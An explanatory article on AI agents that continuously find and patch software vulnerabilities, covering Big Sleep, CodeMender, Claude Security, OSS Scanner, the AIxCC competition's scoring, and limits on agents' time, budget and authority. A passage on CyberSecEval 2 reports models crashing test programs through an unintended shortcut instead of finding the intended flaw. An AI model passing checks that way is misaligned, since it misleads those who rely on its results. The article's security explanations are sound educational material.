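# AI agents that continuously find and patch software vulnerabilities, and how their runs are limited

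## What these systems are and where they came from

AI agents that find and patch software vulnerabilities are programs built around large language models. They search source code for security flaws, test whether the flaws are real, and write changes that remove them. By late 2026, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Microsoft all operated such systems, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had already run two public competitions between machines that did the same job. Much of the code the agents search is open source, so anyone may read it. A few maintainers, often unpaid, decide which changes to accept. Companies also use the agents on their own private code.

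### A missing length check

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow. For example, a hypothetical program displays picture files, which may include a caption preceded by a number giving its length. The program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the caption, reads the number, and copies that many bytes from the file into that memory. The programmer forgot to check that the number is no larger than 64.

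Suppose an image program reserves 64 bytes of memory for a picture's caption but doesn't check the caption's length. A 20-byte caption displays correctly, so the mistake can go unnoticed for years. If a file gives the length as 200, the program writes 136 bytes past the end of the reserved space, over whatever it keeps next in memory. This usually crashes the program, but an attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may be able to influence what it does next. Security engineers call this a buffer overflow. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) cites one in libwebp, a widely used image library, that an attacker exploited to break into iPhones without any action by their owners.

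The standard automatic way to find such a flaw is fuzzing, which means testing a program with large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. A fuzzer might start from a few valid pictures and alter them at random until one has a length above 64. Opening the whole picture viewer for every attempt would be slow, so an engineer writes a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to one part of the codebase, here the caption reader. An overflow of a byte or two may not crash anything, so engineers also compile the code with a sanitizer, a compiler tool that makes the program report an illegal memory access as it happens.

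Fuzzing raises few false alarms because every report comes with an input that made the program fail. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts the false-positive rate of OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, near zero. But fuzzing can miss parts of a program entirely. If no harness calls the caption reader, the fuzzer can run for a year without reaching the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities, found such a case in the database engine SQLite, where the OSS-Fuzz harness left out the extension that contained the bug.

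Static analysis, the other established method, examines code without running it, typically by matching it against known bad patterns. Anthropic says it catches common problems such as exposed passwords but often misses flaws in a program's logic or access rules. In the picture viewer, a rule against copying a length straight from a file would flag the right line, but it would probably also flag a dozen similar lines where the programmer checked the length in another function. A language model can read both functions, though it can also misread them and confidently report a flaw that does not exist.

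This is why the proof of vulnerability, or PoV, is important. A PoV is an input that reproducibly triggers the flaw, such as the file with the 200 in it for the picture viewer. Anyone who doubts the report can run the program on that file and see the flaw for themselves. A PoV need not show that an attacker could achieve anything beyond a crash. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the design and results of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), the second of DARPA's competitions, reports that a crash was enough there.

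A patch is a change to source code meant to remove a flaw. The right patch here is a single line that rejects any caption longer than 64 bytes. Two wrong patches are just as easy to write. One rejects only the number 200, which defeats the PoV but leaves the vulnerability in place. The other deletes captions altogether, which removes the vulnerability but breaks the program for its users. AIxCC therefore defined a patch as a fix that resolves the vulnerability and preserves functionality. Whoever writes it, a patch reaches users only after a maintainer merges it, or accepts it into the project's official code.

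### Agents, runs and the task that never ends

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, such as a code search, a compiler and a debugger. It writes a request to use one of them, and ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request. The loop ends when the model reports a result or the surrounding software stops it. On the picture viewer, an agent might search for places where the program copies data out of a file, open the caption reader, and build a file with an oversized length. It might then run the viewer on that file, read the sanitizer's report, edit the code, and run the viewer on the same file again.

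Many of these steps fail, and the agent bases its next step on the failure. In a log that Google Project Zero published from its SQLite work, a test stopped because the program lacked a module, so the model searched the source code for a built-in substitute.

The model and the tools need not sit on the same machine. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, the documentation for Google's patching agent, describes a reasoning part on Google's servers and a client program on the customer's computer. The client executes the commands and sends back the results, along with the snippets of code that the agent needs. (Google uses the word "harness" for the software around the model, which has nothing to do with a fuzzing harness.)

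DARPA's broader term, cyber reasoning system (CRS), means any system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities without human help during its run. A CRS may contain several agents alongside conventional fuzzers, but the CRSs that competed in 2016 used no large language models.

Suppose the picture viewer's maintainers want a program with no exploitable flaws, rather than just one fix. This is a standing task, meaning that it has no natural end. The maintainers add code every week, and any addition may introduce another missing check. Even in unchanged code, a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that there are no flaws, because a better model or a new harness may later find one that the search missed.

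Agents work on a standing task in separate runs, each with a start, a target and a stop. The programme lasts because something keeps starting new runs. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for companies, starts them on a schedule. Anthropic added scheduled scans because customers wanted ongoing coverage instead of one-off audits, according to its *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026). At Google, changes to the code trigger runs. Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan (2026) say in *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* that agents scan every change the company deploys there.

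Runs vary widely in size. Google Cloud's manual for CodeMender includes a sample of the summary printed at the end of a command. It shows a run that took 14 tool steps and 3 minutes 42 seconds and used 60,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which providers measure a model's work), though this example may not reflect typical use. The systems in the AIxCC final ran for around 143 hours without human intervention, but they worked through many separate targets in that time.

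### Time, money and authority

A run ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on its time, its compute and money, or its authority.

Time is the simplest limit. A fuzzer never finishes on its own, so somebody has to decide when to stop it. A limit on compute is also a limit on spending, because cloud providers charge for machines and AI companies charge for tokens. Kilian and Ingram argue that most open-source projects can't afford to scan large repositories continuously with the most capable models, and they give this as one reason to keep conventional fuzzing.

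Authority covers what the agent may execute, submit and merge. To test the caption flaw, the agent must run a file designed to corrupt memory, so it needs a machine where the corruption does no harm. Submitting a report takes up a maintainer's time even when the report is wrong. Merging a patch changes the program for everyone who uses it, and a bad patch can do more damage than the flaw it was meant to fix.

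The AIxCC final set limits of all three kinds in advance. Besides the 143 hours, each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credits, according to Zhang and colleagues. Each system ran in an isolated network and could reach only the competition's interface, the components needed to build the software, and the language models. Its developers could not interact with it until the round ended.

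Commercial products leave more of this to the customer, but a person still makes the final decision. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) write in *Now in preview* that developers review and approve every CodeMender patch before it enters a repository. Anthropic likewise promises on the *Claude Security* product page that "[n]othing ships without your approval."

### From OSS-Fuzz to the services of 2026

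Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to fuzz open-source projects continuously and for free, and it has since reported tens of thousands of bugs. For most of its history it only reported bugs, and maintainers had to write the harnesses and the fixes. In 2023, Google showed that language models could write some of the harnesses.

In August 2016 DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. DARPA (2016) called it the first hacking tournament played entirely by machines. For more than eight hours, seven cyber reasoning systems searched unfamiliar software for flaws, patched their own copies and attacked their opponents' copies. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize and an invitation to compete against human experts. DARPA's programme manager expected it to finish last in that contest. The final differed from ordinary software maintenance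 because the organisers had written the target programs for the occasion, and the systems worked on compiled binaries, without the source code that a maintainer would edit.

AIxCC, which DARPA ran with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025, moved the contest to real open-source projects in C and Java. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI collaborated with the organisers. Forty-two teams entered, seven passed the semifinal in 2024, and the final took place in August 2025. The organisers planted most of the vulnerabilities so that a language model could not recall the answers from its training data, and modelled them on historical flaws. The challenges used the build tools and harnesses of OSS-Fuzz.

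During the semifinal, one competitor, Team Atlanta, found a minor bug in SQLite, which prompted Google to try its own agent, Big Sleep, on the same program. Big Sleep is a joint project of Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind that uses a language model to look for unknown vulnerabilities. In October 2024 the team reported a more serious flaw to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day. Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an exploitable memory flaw in widely used software, but the team thought a fuzzer built specially for the target would probably have done at least as well.

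Big Sleep found flaws that people then repaired, whereas CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced on 6 October 2025, writes the repairs itself. By then open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes over six months, and researchers had checked each patch before sending it. On 21 July 2026 Google Cloud gave customers a preview of a managed version that also handles scanning and verification. Eight days later Google connected the agent to OSS-Fuzz, so a crash report for an eligible C or C++ project can now include a proposed patch.

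Other companies entered the field in 2026, and better models explain much of the timing. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, language models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Security, which scans a customer's repositories and proposes patches, in public beta on 30 April.

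OpenAI followed on 22 June with Patch the Planet, a joint effort with the security firm Trail of Bits, which was an AIxCC finalist. It is more a team of engineers equipped with agents than a scanner. The engineers review every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it because, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the models produce many false positives. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects after the first week.

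Such manual review is slow. Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software over six months, and its staff checked about 6,000 of them. OSS Scanner, which the company launched on 8 October, periodically scans enrolled projects for free and, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, sends them the reports without human review. Anthropic recommends it only for projects that already keep up with the serious reports they receive. On 28 October GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts much of the world's open-source code, extended its own AI scanner from proposed changes to whole repositories (GitHub, *AI Scan for repositories in public preview*, 2026).

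On 17 November, GitHub and Microsoft announced a pilot called Codename MDASH, which took the opposite approach to OSS Scanner. It reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model did the scanning, GitHub's security laboratory removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers verified the rest and worked out fixes, which took an average of about two days per project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program among the six, said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour,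 before work on the fix could start.

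## What starts a run and how much code it covers

A run starts when a project publishes a release, someone merges a change, another tool raises an alert, a scheduled date arrives, or a maintainer asks for a scan. The starting event largely determines what the agent receives, how much code it searches and what it must return. The AIxCC final is the best-documented case, because Zhang and colleagues worked from the organisers' database and published the scoring formulas. Runs in the final started from releases, merges and alerts. Scheduled and requested runs are offered by the services of 2026, whose operators have published less about how they work.

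### Releases, merges and alerts

The organisers built the final on GitHub to imitate ordinary open-source development. When something relevant happened in a repository, GitHub sent an automatic notification (a webhook) to the organisers' software, which then sent out a challenge. Each challenge contained a project's source code, the tools to build it and, nearly always, one or more harnesses.

A new release, which is a version of the code that maintainers mark as ready for users, started a full scan. Each system had to search the whole codebase and return PoVs and patches for whatever it found. These codebases ranged from about 19,000 lines in shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy, to 4.9 million in Wireshark, which analyses network traffic.

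A delta scan started when a maintainer merged a change, which developers usually submit as a pull request so that others can review it first. The systems then had to find and patch flaws in the change itself. Changes containing a flaw planted by the organisers were between 163 and 1,407 lines long. Some changes without a planted flaw were far bigger. One change to the networking library Mongoose was more than a million lines long, which was more code than any project in the final except Wireshark had in total.

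Of the 48 challenges that came with harnesses, 32 were delta scans and 16 were full scans. These challenges drew on 24 projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. Five more challenges had no harnesses, and the organisers did not score them. The full scans contained 33 known vulnerabilities and the delta scans 30. Eight challenges had no known vulnerabilities, so a system could gain from them only by finding a flaw that the organisers had not put there.

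Several companies now start runs from changes to live code. OpenAI's Codex Security Cloud reviews new commits, or recorded changes, in GitHub repositories and prepares fixes for a developer to review (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits*). CodeMender can work inside a team's continuous integration system, which builds and tests each change automatically (Tarre, 2026, *Google launches CodeMender to scan & fix vulnerabilities*). GitHub's AI Scan began with pull requests. Scanning a pull request can catch a flaw before it enters the official code, an advantage over the AIxCC final, where the flaw was already there when the systems started.

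The systems also had the narrower job of judging whether alerts were valid. During the final, the organisers sent them 13 alerts in SARIF, a standard file format that static analysers commonly use to report suspected flaws. Eight were valid, so a system that approved every one would have been right 62% of the time. With so few alerts, the final was a weak test of how well the systems could judge them.

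A fuzzer alert gives the agent more information. When Google passes an OSS-Fuzz crash report to CodeMender, for example, the agent already has a PoV and can go straight to the patch.

### How the final scored the answers

By the end of a challenge, a system might have a PoV, a patch and a verdict on an alert, all for the same flaw. A maintainer who received them separately could investigate that flaw three times, so the organisers also asked the systems to bundle related findings into one report for each vulnerability.

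| Submission | Points if immediate | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| Verdict on an alert | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bundle linking all three | 7 | 5 |

The organisers set these weights based on how much each submission helps a developer. A patch removes the problem, whereas a PoV only demonstrates it. Verdicts on alerts earned least, partly because the organisers considered them semi-subjective. A correct bundle earned half the combined score of the PoV and patch, plus 1 point for linking the PoV to the alert and 2 for linking the patch to it. If any link was wrong, the system lost that amount instead.

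The organisers multiplied the score for each PoV, patch and verdict by 0.5 + (time remaining ÷ twice the total time), so its value fell steadily from full points at the start to half at the deadline. The time limit for PoVs and patches was 12 hours in a full challenge and 6 in a delta challenge. A system could replace an earlier submission with a better one, but only the last submission for each vulnerability counted, and it earned fewer points for being later.

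The organisers then multiplied the total for the challenge by an accuracy factor:

1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate ones. At 90% accuracy the factor is 0.9999, so a system loses almost no points. At 50% the factor is 0.9375, a loss of about 6%, and at 40% it is 0.8704, a loss of about 13%. The penalty becomes severe only when most submissions are inaccurate. A system with 10% accuracy would lose about two thirds of its points.

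Suppose the picture viewer is a delta challenge with six hours on the clock:

- The system submits a PoV after 90 minutes, when three quarters of the time remains, and earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points.
- It submits a correct patch after three hours and earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points.
- It correctly links the two, which adds half of their sum, or 3.125 points.

The total is 9.375. If the system had also sent three PoVs that nobody could reproduce, half of its six submissions would have been inaccurate, and the total would have dropped by less than 0.6 points, to 8.79.

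A wrong bundle reduces the score much more. If the patch fixed a different flaw in the same challenge, the PoV and the patch would keep their points, but the system would lose 3.125 points for the bundle instead of gaining them. The total would fall to 3.125, a third of the original, before a further cut of about 1% for accuracy. The organisers reasoned that an incorrect bundle wastes most of a developer's effort.

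The penalty for ordinary errors was deliberately low, to encourage teams to try new techniques. A maintainer would probably set it higher. By the ImageMagick maintainer's estimate, three false reports could take up to three hours to read, though a proof of vulnerability (PoV) that doesn't work is quicker to dismiss.

Some imperfect submissions didn't affect accuracy. A second working PoV for the same flaw was neutral because extra PoVs help to test patches. A patch that stopped the flaw but failed the project's functionality tests earned nothing but was also neutral. The organisers reasoned that a system may not have all of a project's tests, and that the project's own automatic checks can catch such a patch. However, they credited only the smallest set of patches that fixed all the confirmed flaws and counted the other working patches as inaccurate, so sending five versions of the same fix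 could lower a system's accuracy.

The semifinal was harder on systems that were better at repair than at search, because a patch counted only if the same system had found the PoV. In the final, the organisers tested patches against every team's PoVs.

### Schedules and requests

Scheduled runs suit a continuous task because they start whether or not the code has changed. In Claude Security, a user selects a repository, or a directory or branch within it, and either starts a scan or schedules regular ones. Anthropic presents this as an alternative to reviewing security only when a release is due. On a weekly schedule, however, a flaw merged the day after a scan goes unexamined for six days, whereas a scan of each change would examine it immediately.

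Each finding from Claude Security includes an explanation, a severity rating, the likely impact, steps to reproduce the flaw and a rating of the model's confidence that it is real. The model also writes instructions for a patch. SecurityWeek reports that findings carry a category from CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and that scans now use Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The public beta began with the weaker Opus 4.7. Webhooks can send the results to tools a team already uses to track work, such as Slack or Jira.

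An agent that scans a codebase repeatedly rereads much of the same code and may raise the same false alarm each time. When Anthropic added scheduled scans in April 2026, it also let users dismiss a finding with a written reason, so that whoever reviews a later scan can see why a colleague rejected it.

Users can start an AI Scan of a whole repository on GitHub by choosing a standard or deep scan from a menu. Their company must first enable AI Scan in its policy, which lets the owners and security managers of its GitHub organisations turn it on. The findings appear in the same list as alerts from CodeQL, GitHub's rule-based analyser. GitHub says AI Scan also covers programming languages that CodeQL does not support.

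OSS Scanner combines a request with a schedule. The request comes once, from a project's core maintainers, who open a pull request that adds their project to a public repository belonging to Anthropic. Anthropic checks by hand that the applicant really is a core maintainer. The application must include:

- the address of the project's code
- a contact address for the reports
- a Dockerfile, which is a set of instructions that installs everything the project depends on and builds it

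The Dockerfile matters because the scan itself runs without internet access, so the agent can't download a missing component halfway through.

Anthropic accepts projects case by case, using criteria similar to those of OSS-Fuzz. It looks for established projects that are critical to infrastructure or to users' security, and gives weight to software that handles input from strangers or that many other projects depend on. It also considers a project's age, how often it changes, its licence and its usage statistics. New projects and forks (modified copies of existing projects) don't usually qualify. Two days after the launch, nine projects were on the list, including Bitcoin Core and the package manager Homebrew.

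An accepted project gets an initial scan and then a bundle of reports by email. Each report explains a suspected flaw and includes a way to reproduce it. Where possible, it also identifies the change that introduced the flaw and proposes a patch. Later scans look for new vulnerabilities and for old ones that earlier scans missed, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*. Anthropic doesn't promise a fixed interval between scans. Their frequency depends on factors such as demand for the service and how widely people use the project, so a less popular project may wait longer.

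Maintainers can pause the service by changing one line in their project's settings file, or leave by deleting its folder. A project that leaves goes back to receiving only the reports that Anthropic's staff have checked.

Enrolment also lets maintainers tell the agent what counts as a flaw. They can specify what to test, which inputs to treat as hostile, how to rate severity and what kind of patches they want. In the picture viewer, they might say that any image file could come from an attacker, but only the computer's owner can edit the settings file. A crash caused by a strange setting would then be an ordinary bug, and reporting it as a serious vulnerability would waste the maintainers' time.

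The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* supports the value of such guidance. While developing its own pipeline for AI audits, the foundation found that information about a project's design, coding standards and deployment drastically reduced false positives. This is the foundation's own account, not a controlled comparison, but it is plausible because source code alone often doesn't show which inputs an attacker can control. The foundation also took part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that gives selected organisations its strongest models for securing software. Before the scans, its security team invited interested projects to work through a threat model, a description of who might attack the software and how. The committees of 75 projects signed up, with more than 180 repositories between them.

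### What a narrow scope saves and misses

CodeMender's users can scan an entire repository, a single folder, or only the files modified since the last scan, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*. A scan of modified files resembles an AIxCC delta scan, except that a one-line edit causes the whole file to be scanned. Claude Security offers a similar choice of a whole repository or one directory. GitHub lets users choose between standard and deep scans, which can cover the same files with different amounts of effort.

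The main reason to narrow a scan is to save time and money. If a team merges twenty changes a day, having an agent read the entire codebase after each one would be slow and expensive. AIxCC's organisers allowed half as long for a delta scan as for a full one. But the saving is proportionally smaller than the reduction in code, because an agent needs a working build of the program to test a suspected flaw, however few lines have changed. In the competition's final, building Wireshark for its full scan took more than eight minutes.

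A scan limited to recent changes can't find old flaws in unchanged code, however good the model is. This is a serious omission. Anthropic says its models have found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, including some that experts had missed in decades of review.

Narrow scans can also miss new flaws. Suppose the picture viewer has a separate file loader that rejects any caption longer than 64 bytes, so the caption reader is safe without a check of its own. A developer raises the loader's limit to 256 to allow longer captions. The edit looks harmless in the loader, the only modified file, but a long caption can now overflow memory in the caption reader. An agent that examines only modified files would probably miss this. An agent that may also read other files for context could trace the caption's length to the caption reader, but this would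 use some of the time the narrow scope was meant to save. A scan of one folder has the same weakness if the loader and the caption reader are in different folders.

Even a scan of the whole repository may miss relevant code, because Claude Security can access only the repository that a customer invites it into. If another team kept the loader as a library in its own repository, the agent might see the caption reader and the call to the loader, but not the line that sets the limit.

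## How the agents find flaws and show that they are real

Even a narrow scan covers more code than an agent can study line by line, so the agent has to guess where a flaw might be and then check. Google's Big Sleep and the systems in the AIxCC final checked their guesses in much the same way, by trying to build a proof of vulnerability (PoV). They differed more in how they chose where to look.

### From Project Naptime to Big Sleep

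Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, which Google Project Zero began in mid-2023 and named after the naps its researchers hoped to take while it worked. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two members of the team, describe four tools that Naptime gave a language model:

- a code browser, which shows the source of a function and the places that refer to it
- a Python interpreter, for calculations and for building complicated inputs
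- a debugger, which runs the program on an input and can pause it to inspect values
- a reporter, which the model uses to claim success or give up

When the model reports a flaw, separate software checks the report, usually by testing whether the program crashes. A false report therefore fails the check, however convincing the model's explanation.

Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's benchmark of small artificial programs with memory flaws. Meta had given each model a whole source file and asked for an answer with no room for reasoning. In that setup, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer overflow tests. With Naptime's tools and up to 16 steps, it scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 with ten attempts. Extra attempts alone explain little of the improvement, because the same model reached only 0.20 after twenty attempts in Meta's setup.

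Naptime makes several separate attempts because models were inefficient at exploring several theories within a single attempt. This is practical because the automatic check identifies successful attempts, so if one in ten succeeds, no researcher has to read the other nine.

But every program in these tests contained a flaw, and the model already knew how to send input to it. Glazunov and Brand point out that in a real codebase, much of the work is finding the right place to look and understanding what an attacker can control.

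Big Sleep reduced that problem by starting from a recent change or a flaw developers had already fixed, and looking for similar mistakes nearby. Security researchers call this variant analysis. Attackers were already doing it by hand, and Google Project Zero thought it suited language models better than an open-ended search. In the 2024 SQLite test, the team collected recent code changes, discarded the trivial ones, and asked the agent to look for related flaws in the current version.

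One of these changes led the agent to a flaw that was only loosely connected to it. SQLite refers to a table's columns by number and uses −1 for the row identifier. One function used the column number to calculate a position in a short array but did not account for −1, so it could write to memory before the start of the array. The agent began with a vague idea that SQLite might mishandle certain query conditions, and it explained the cause clearly only after its test input had crashed the program.

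The crash came from a debugging check that SQLite's released version doesn't contain. The researchers tested a release build and found that the bad write went ahead and corrupted a pointer, probably in a way an attacker could exploit.

The team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing. The OSS-Fuzz harness couldn't reach it, and another existing harness contained an older version of the function without the flaw. The team therefore ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on the same command-line program that the agent had used, with the relevant SQL keywords among its starting inputs. After 150 CPU-hours, AFL had not found the flaw. Fuzzers like AFL favour inputs that reach new code, but that did little to lead AFL to this flaw. Fuzzing seemed to find it quickly only when started from an input very close to the one that caused the crash.

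AFL was a fairly weak baseline here because it alters text without regard to grammar, so SQLite rejects most of the results as invalid SQL.

### A search guided by threat intelligence

In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another serious SQLite flaw, this time with help from the company's threat intelligence group, which tracks attackers. According to *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025), only attackers knew of the flaw, and they were about to use it. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

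The flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2025-6965. It corrupted memory when a query contained more aggregate terms, such as sums and averages, than there were columns available for them. SQLite's developers fixed it in late June, before Google's announcement.

Much less is known about the search. *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Joyce, 2025) says a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to go through two versions of the source code by hand. This suggests that the agent compared an older version with a newer one, much as in a delta scan. But Google refused to give technical details, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, so it is unclear what the intelligence group told Big Sleep or how Google knew that an attack was coming.

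SecurityWeek also found no reports of attackers exploiting SQLite flaws, and no SQLite flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. This is weak evidence against Google's claim about the attack, since the list is incomplete and a prevented attack would not appear on it. However, Google is the only source for the claim.

In August 2025 Google said Big Sleep had reported its first 20 vulnerabilities. Most were in open-source software, including ImageMagick and the audio and video library FFmpeg, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*. The total doesn't show how many runs found nothing, so it is weak evidence of how often the agent succeeds.

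### Two pipelines in the AIxCC final

The AIxCC final gives a better idea of success rates because the organisers knew which flaws they had planted. The rules required finalists to release their systems as open source, according to Team Atlanta's *ATLANTIS* (2025), so outsiders can see how each one searched for flaws. Zhang and colleagues compared all seven systems and found two main ways of producing PoVs, which most teams combined.

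In one, language models helped a fuzzer, which works better with good starting inputs, or seeds. Five teams brought collections of seeds from public databases. Six teams also had models create seeds, usually by writing Python scripts to generate them. For the picture viewer, a model could read the harness, work out that it needs a valid picture with a caption, and write a script that produces hundreds of such pictures. If the fuzzer then got stuck at a check it couldn't pass by making random changes, the model could read the check and construct an input that passed.

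In the other pipeline, models and static analysers first listed possible flaws, often by looking for functions that programmers tend to misuse, and filtered out the least likely. An agent then ran the program to try to trigger each remaining flaw, and used the result to adjust its next attempt. Some teams split this work between an agent that tried to reach the suspicious code and another that tried to make that code fail.

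Each pipeline could use the other's partial results. Suppose an agent suspects a flaw in the caption reader but produces only a valid picture with a 60-byte caption. The picture fails as a PoV but is a good seed for a fuzzer, which might change the 60 to a 200. The fuzzer could report to the agent which parts of the program its inputs had reached, and pass on any inputs that reached the suspicious code without triggering a flaw.

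Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes a disagreement among the finalists over whether AI should replace traditional tools or supplement them. Their systems ranged widely between the two:

| Team | System | How it searched | Points for PoVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | Many independent search modules that shared seeds | 79.6 |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | Fixed workflows, with mid-priced models where traditional tools fell short | 52.4 |
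| Theori | RoboDuck | Largely autonomous agents working from a list of suspected flaws | 54.3 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | Many model-based strategies alongside basic fuzzing | 52.3 |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 53 components covering the widest range of techniques | 47.8 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | Fuzzing and program analysis, with models in minor roles | 70.1 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | Fuzzing, with several models supporting it | 1.5 |

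FuzzingBrain did the least to improve its fuzzers. BugBuster relied on fuzzing and came second for PoVs, though it earned 49.1 of its 70.1 points on C projects. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, which both relied heavily on language models, scored highest on Java, with 31.6 and 29.7 points. These scores only roughly reflect how well the methods work, because several systems broke down partway through the final.

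### What a proof of vulnerability proves

Because anyone can rerun a PoV, the organisers could score the systems automatically. Glazunov and Brand argue that a program crash is an unambiguous result, whereas people and language models who grade written explanations can accept plausible but vague ones.

A crash doesn't necessarily come from the flaw someone was looking for. In one set of CyberSecEval 2 tests, many programs stopped whenever they read an unexpected character, so a model could crash them without finding the intended memory flaw. When the researchers removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best score with Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

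The number of PoVs is also a poor measure of the number of flaws. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 for a single vulnerability. Every team tried to remove duplicates, typically by comparing where and how the program had crashed.

Some flaws never produce a PoV of this kind. If the picture viewer let one user open another's private album, the program wouldn't crash and a memory sanitizer would report nothing. Tools can catch some flaws in a program's logic by treating a forbidden action, such as opening a file outside a permitted folder, as a failure. The AIxCC final included flaws of that type, especially in Java. But somebody has to define the forbidden action first, and access rules often differ between programs.

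A PoV in the final also had to work through a harness, so flaws that no harness could reach were excluded. Other flaws are easy to see in the code but hard to trigger. Three teams therefore wrote some patches without a PoV, usually late in a challenge to limit the effect of mistakes. Carney reports in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that three of the 11 patches for real flaws were written without a PoV.

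PoVs were less useful for judging the 13 static-analysis alerts. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and FuzzingBrain mainly approved an alert when it matched one of their PoVs, but they had no equivalent evidence for rejecting an alert. FuzzingBrain approved seven alerts and Trail of Bits one, all correctly. Team Atlanta approved eight, but two were invalid. BugBuster asked a language model for a verdict and got 10 of the 13 right, only two more than if it had approved them all.

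### What the finalists found

Together, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. Carney, who managed AIxCC for DARPA, first reported these as 77% and 61% of 70 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later corrected the total to 63, raising the rates to 86% and 68%. The seven flaws dropped from the total were probably in the five unscored challenges without harnesses, since Carney's slides covered all 53 challenges and Zhang and colleagues counted 63 flaws in the other 48.

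The 68% is a share of all 63 planted flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of the vulnerabilities the teams identified. The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, but sometimes one team found a flaw and another patched it.

In the semifinal a year earlier, the competitors had found 22 of 59 flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). The final used different projects and flaws and gave the teams much larger budgets, so better systems account for only part of the improvement.

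The 86% also combines the results of seven systems. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that Buttercup, which came second overall, found 28 vulnerabilities, about half the combined total. A project that ran only one of these systems would probably miss many flaws that another would catch.

The systems also found flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and sources give three different totals:

- **18:** DARPA's count when it announced the winners in August 2025, before disclosure to maintainers was complete. It had six flaws in C and 12 in Java, and the maintainers of systemd, which manages services on Linux, had independently found and fixed one of them.
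- **25:** Zhang and colleagues' later count from the competition's database, with ten in C and 15 in Java. The systems patched 12.
- **27:** the number of issues that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced and confirmed after several rounds of testing, according to OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation.

The later totals are higher partly because people had more time to check the results. Differences in how they grouped related crashes may explain the rest of the increase, since two crashes with the same cause can count as one flaw or two.

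Many of these flaws were fairly modest. Four of the ten in C were integer overflows, where a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. Most of the Java flaws made a program run out of memory or stack space. Such flaws can let an attacker stop a service, but usually not take control of it.

One team has since continued the search outside the competition. FuzzingBrain reports 62 further flaws in 26 open-source projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Those confirmations are useful evidence because maintainers know the code and gain nothing by inflating the total.

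### How much the language models added

Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were to find by running ordinary fuzzers in parallel on the same challenges. They gave each relevant harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeated the test three times. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws (54%) in at least one run. They found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often had to follow stricter formats.

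The test was easier than the competition because the researchers ran only the harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, whereas a system in the final might have had to divide its machines among dozens of harnesses. Even so, more than half of the flaws could be found without a language model. The organisers had made some flaws easy on purpose because they wanted to test patching and the removal of duplicates.

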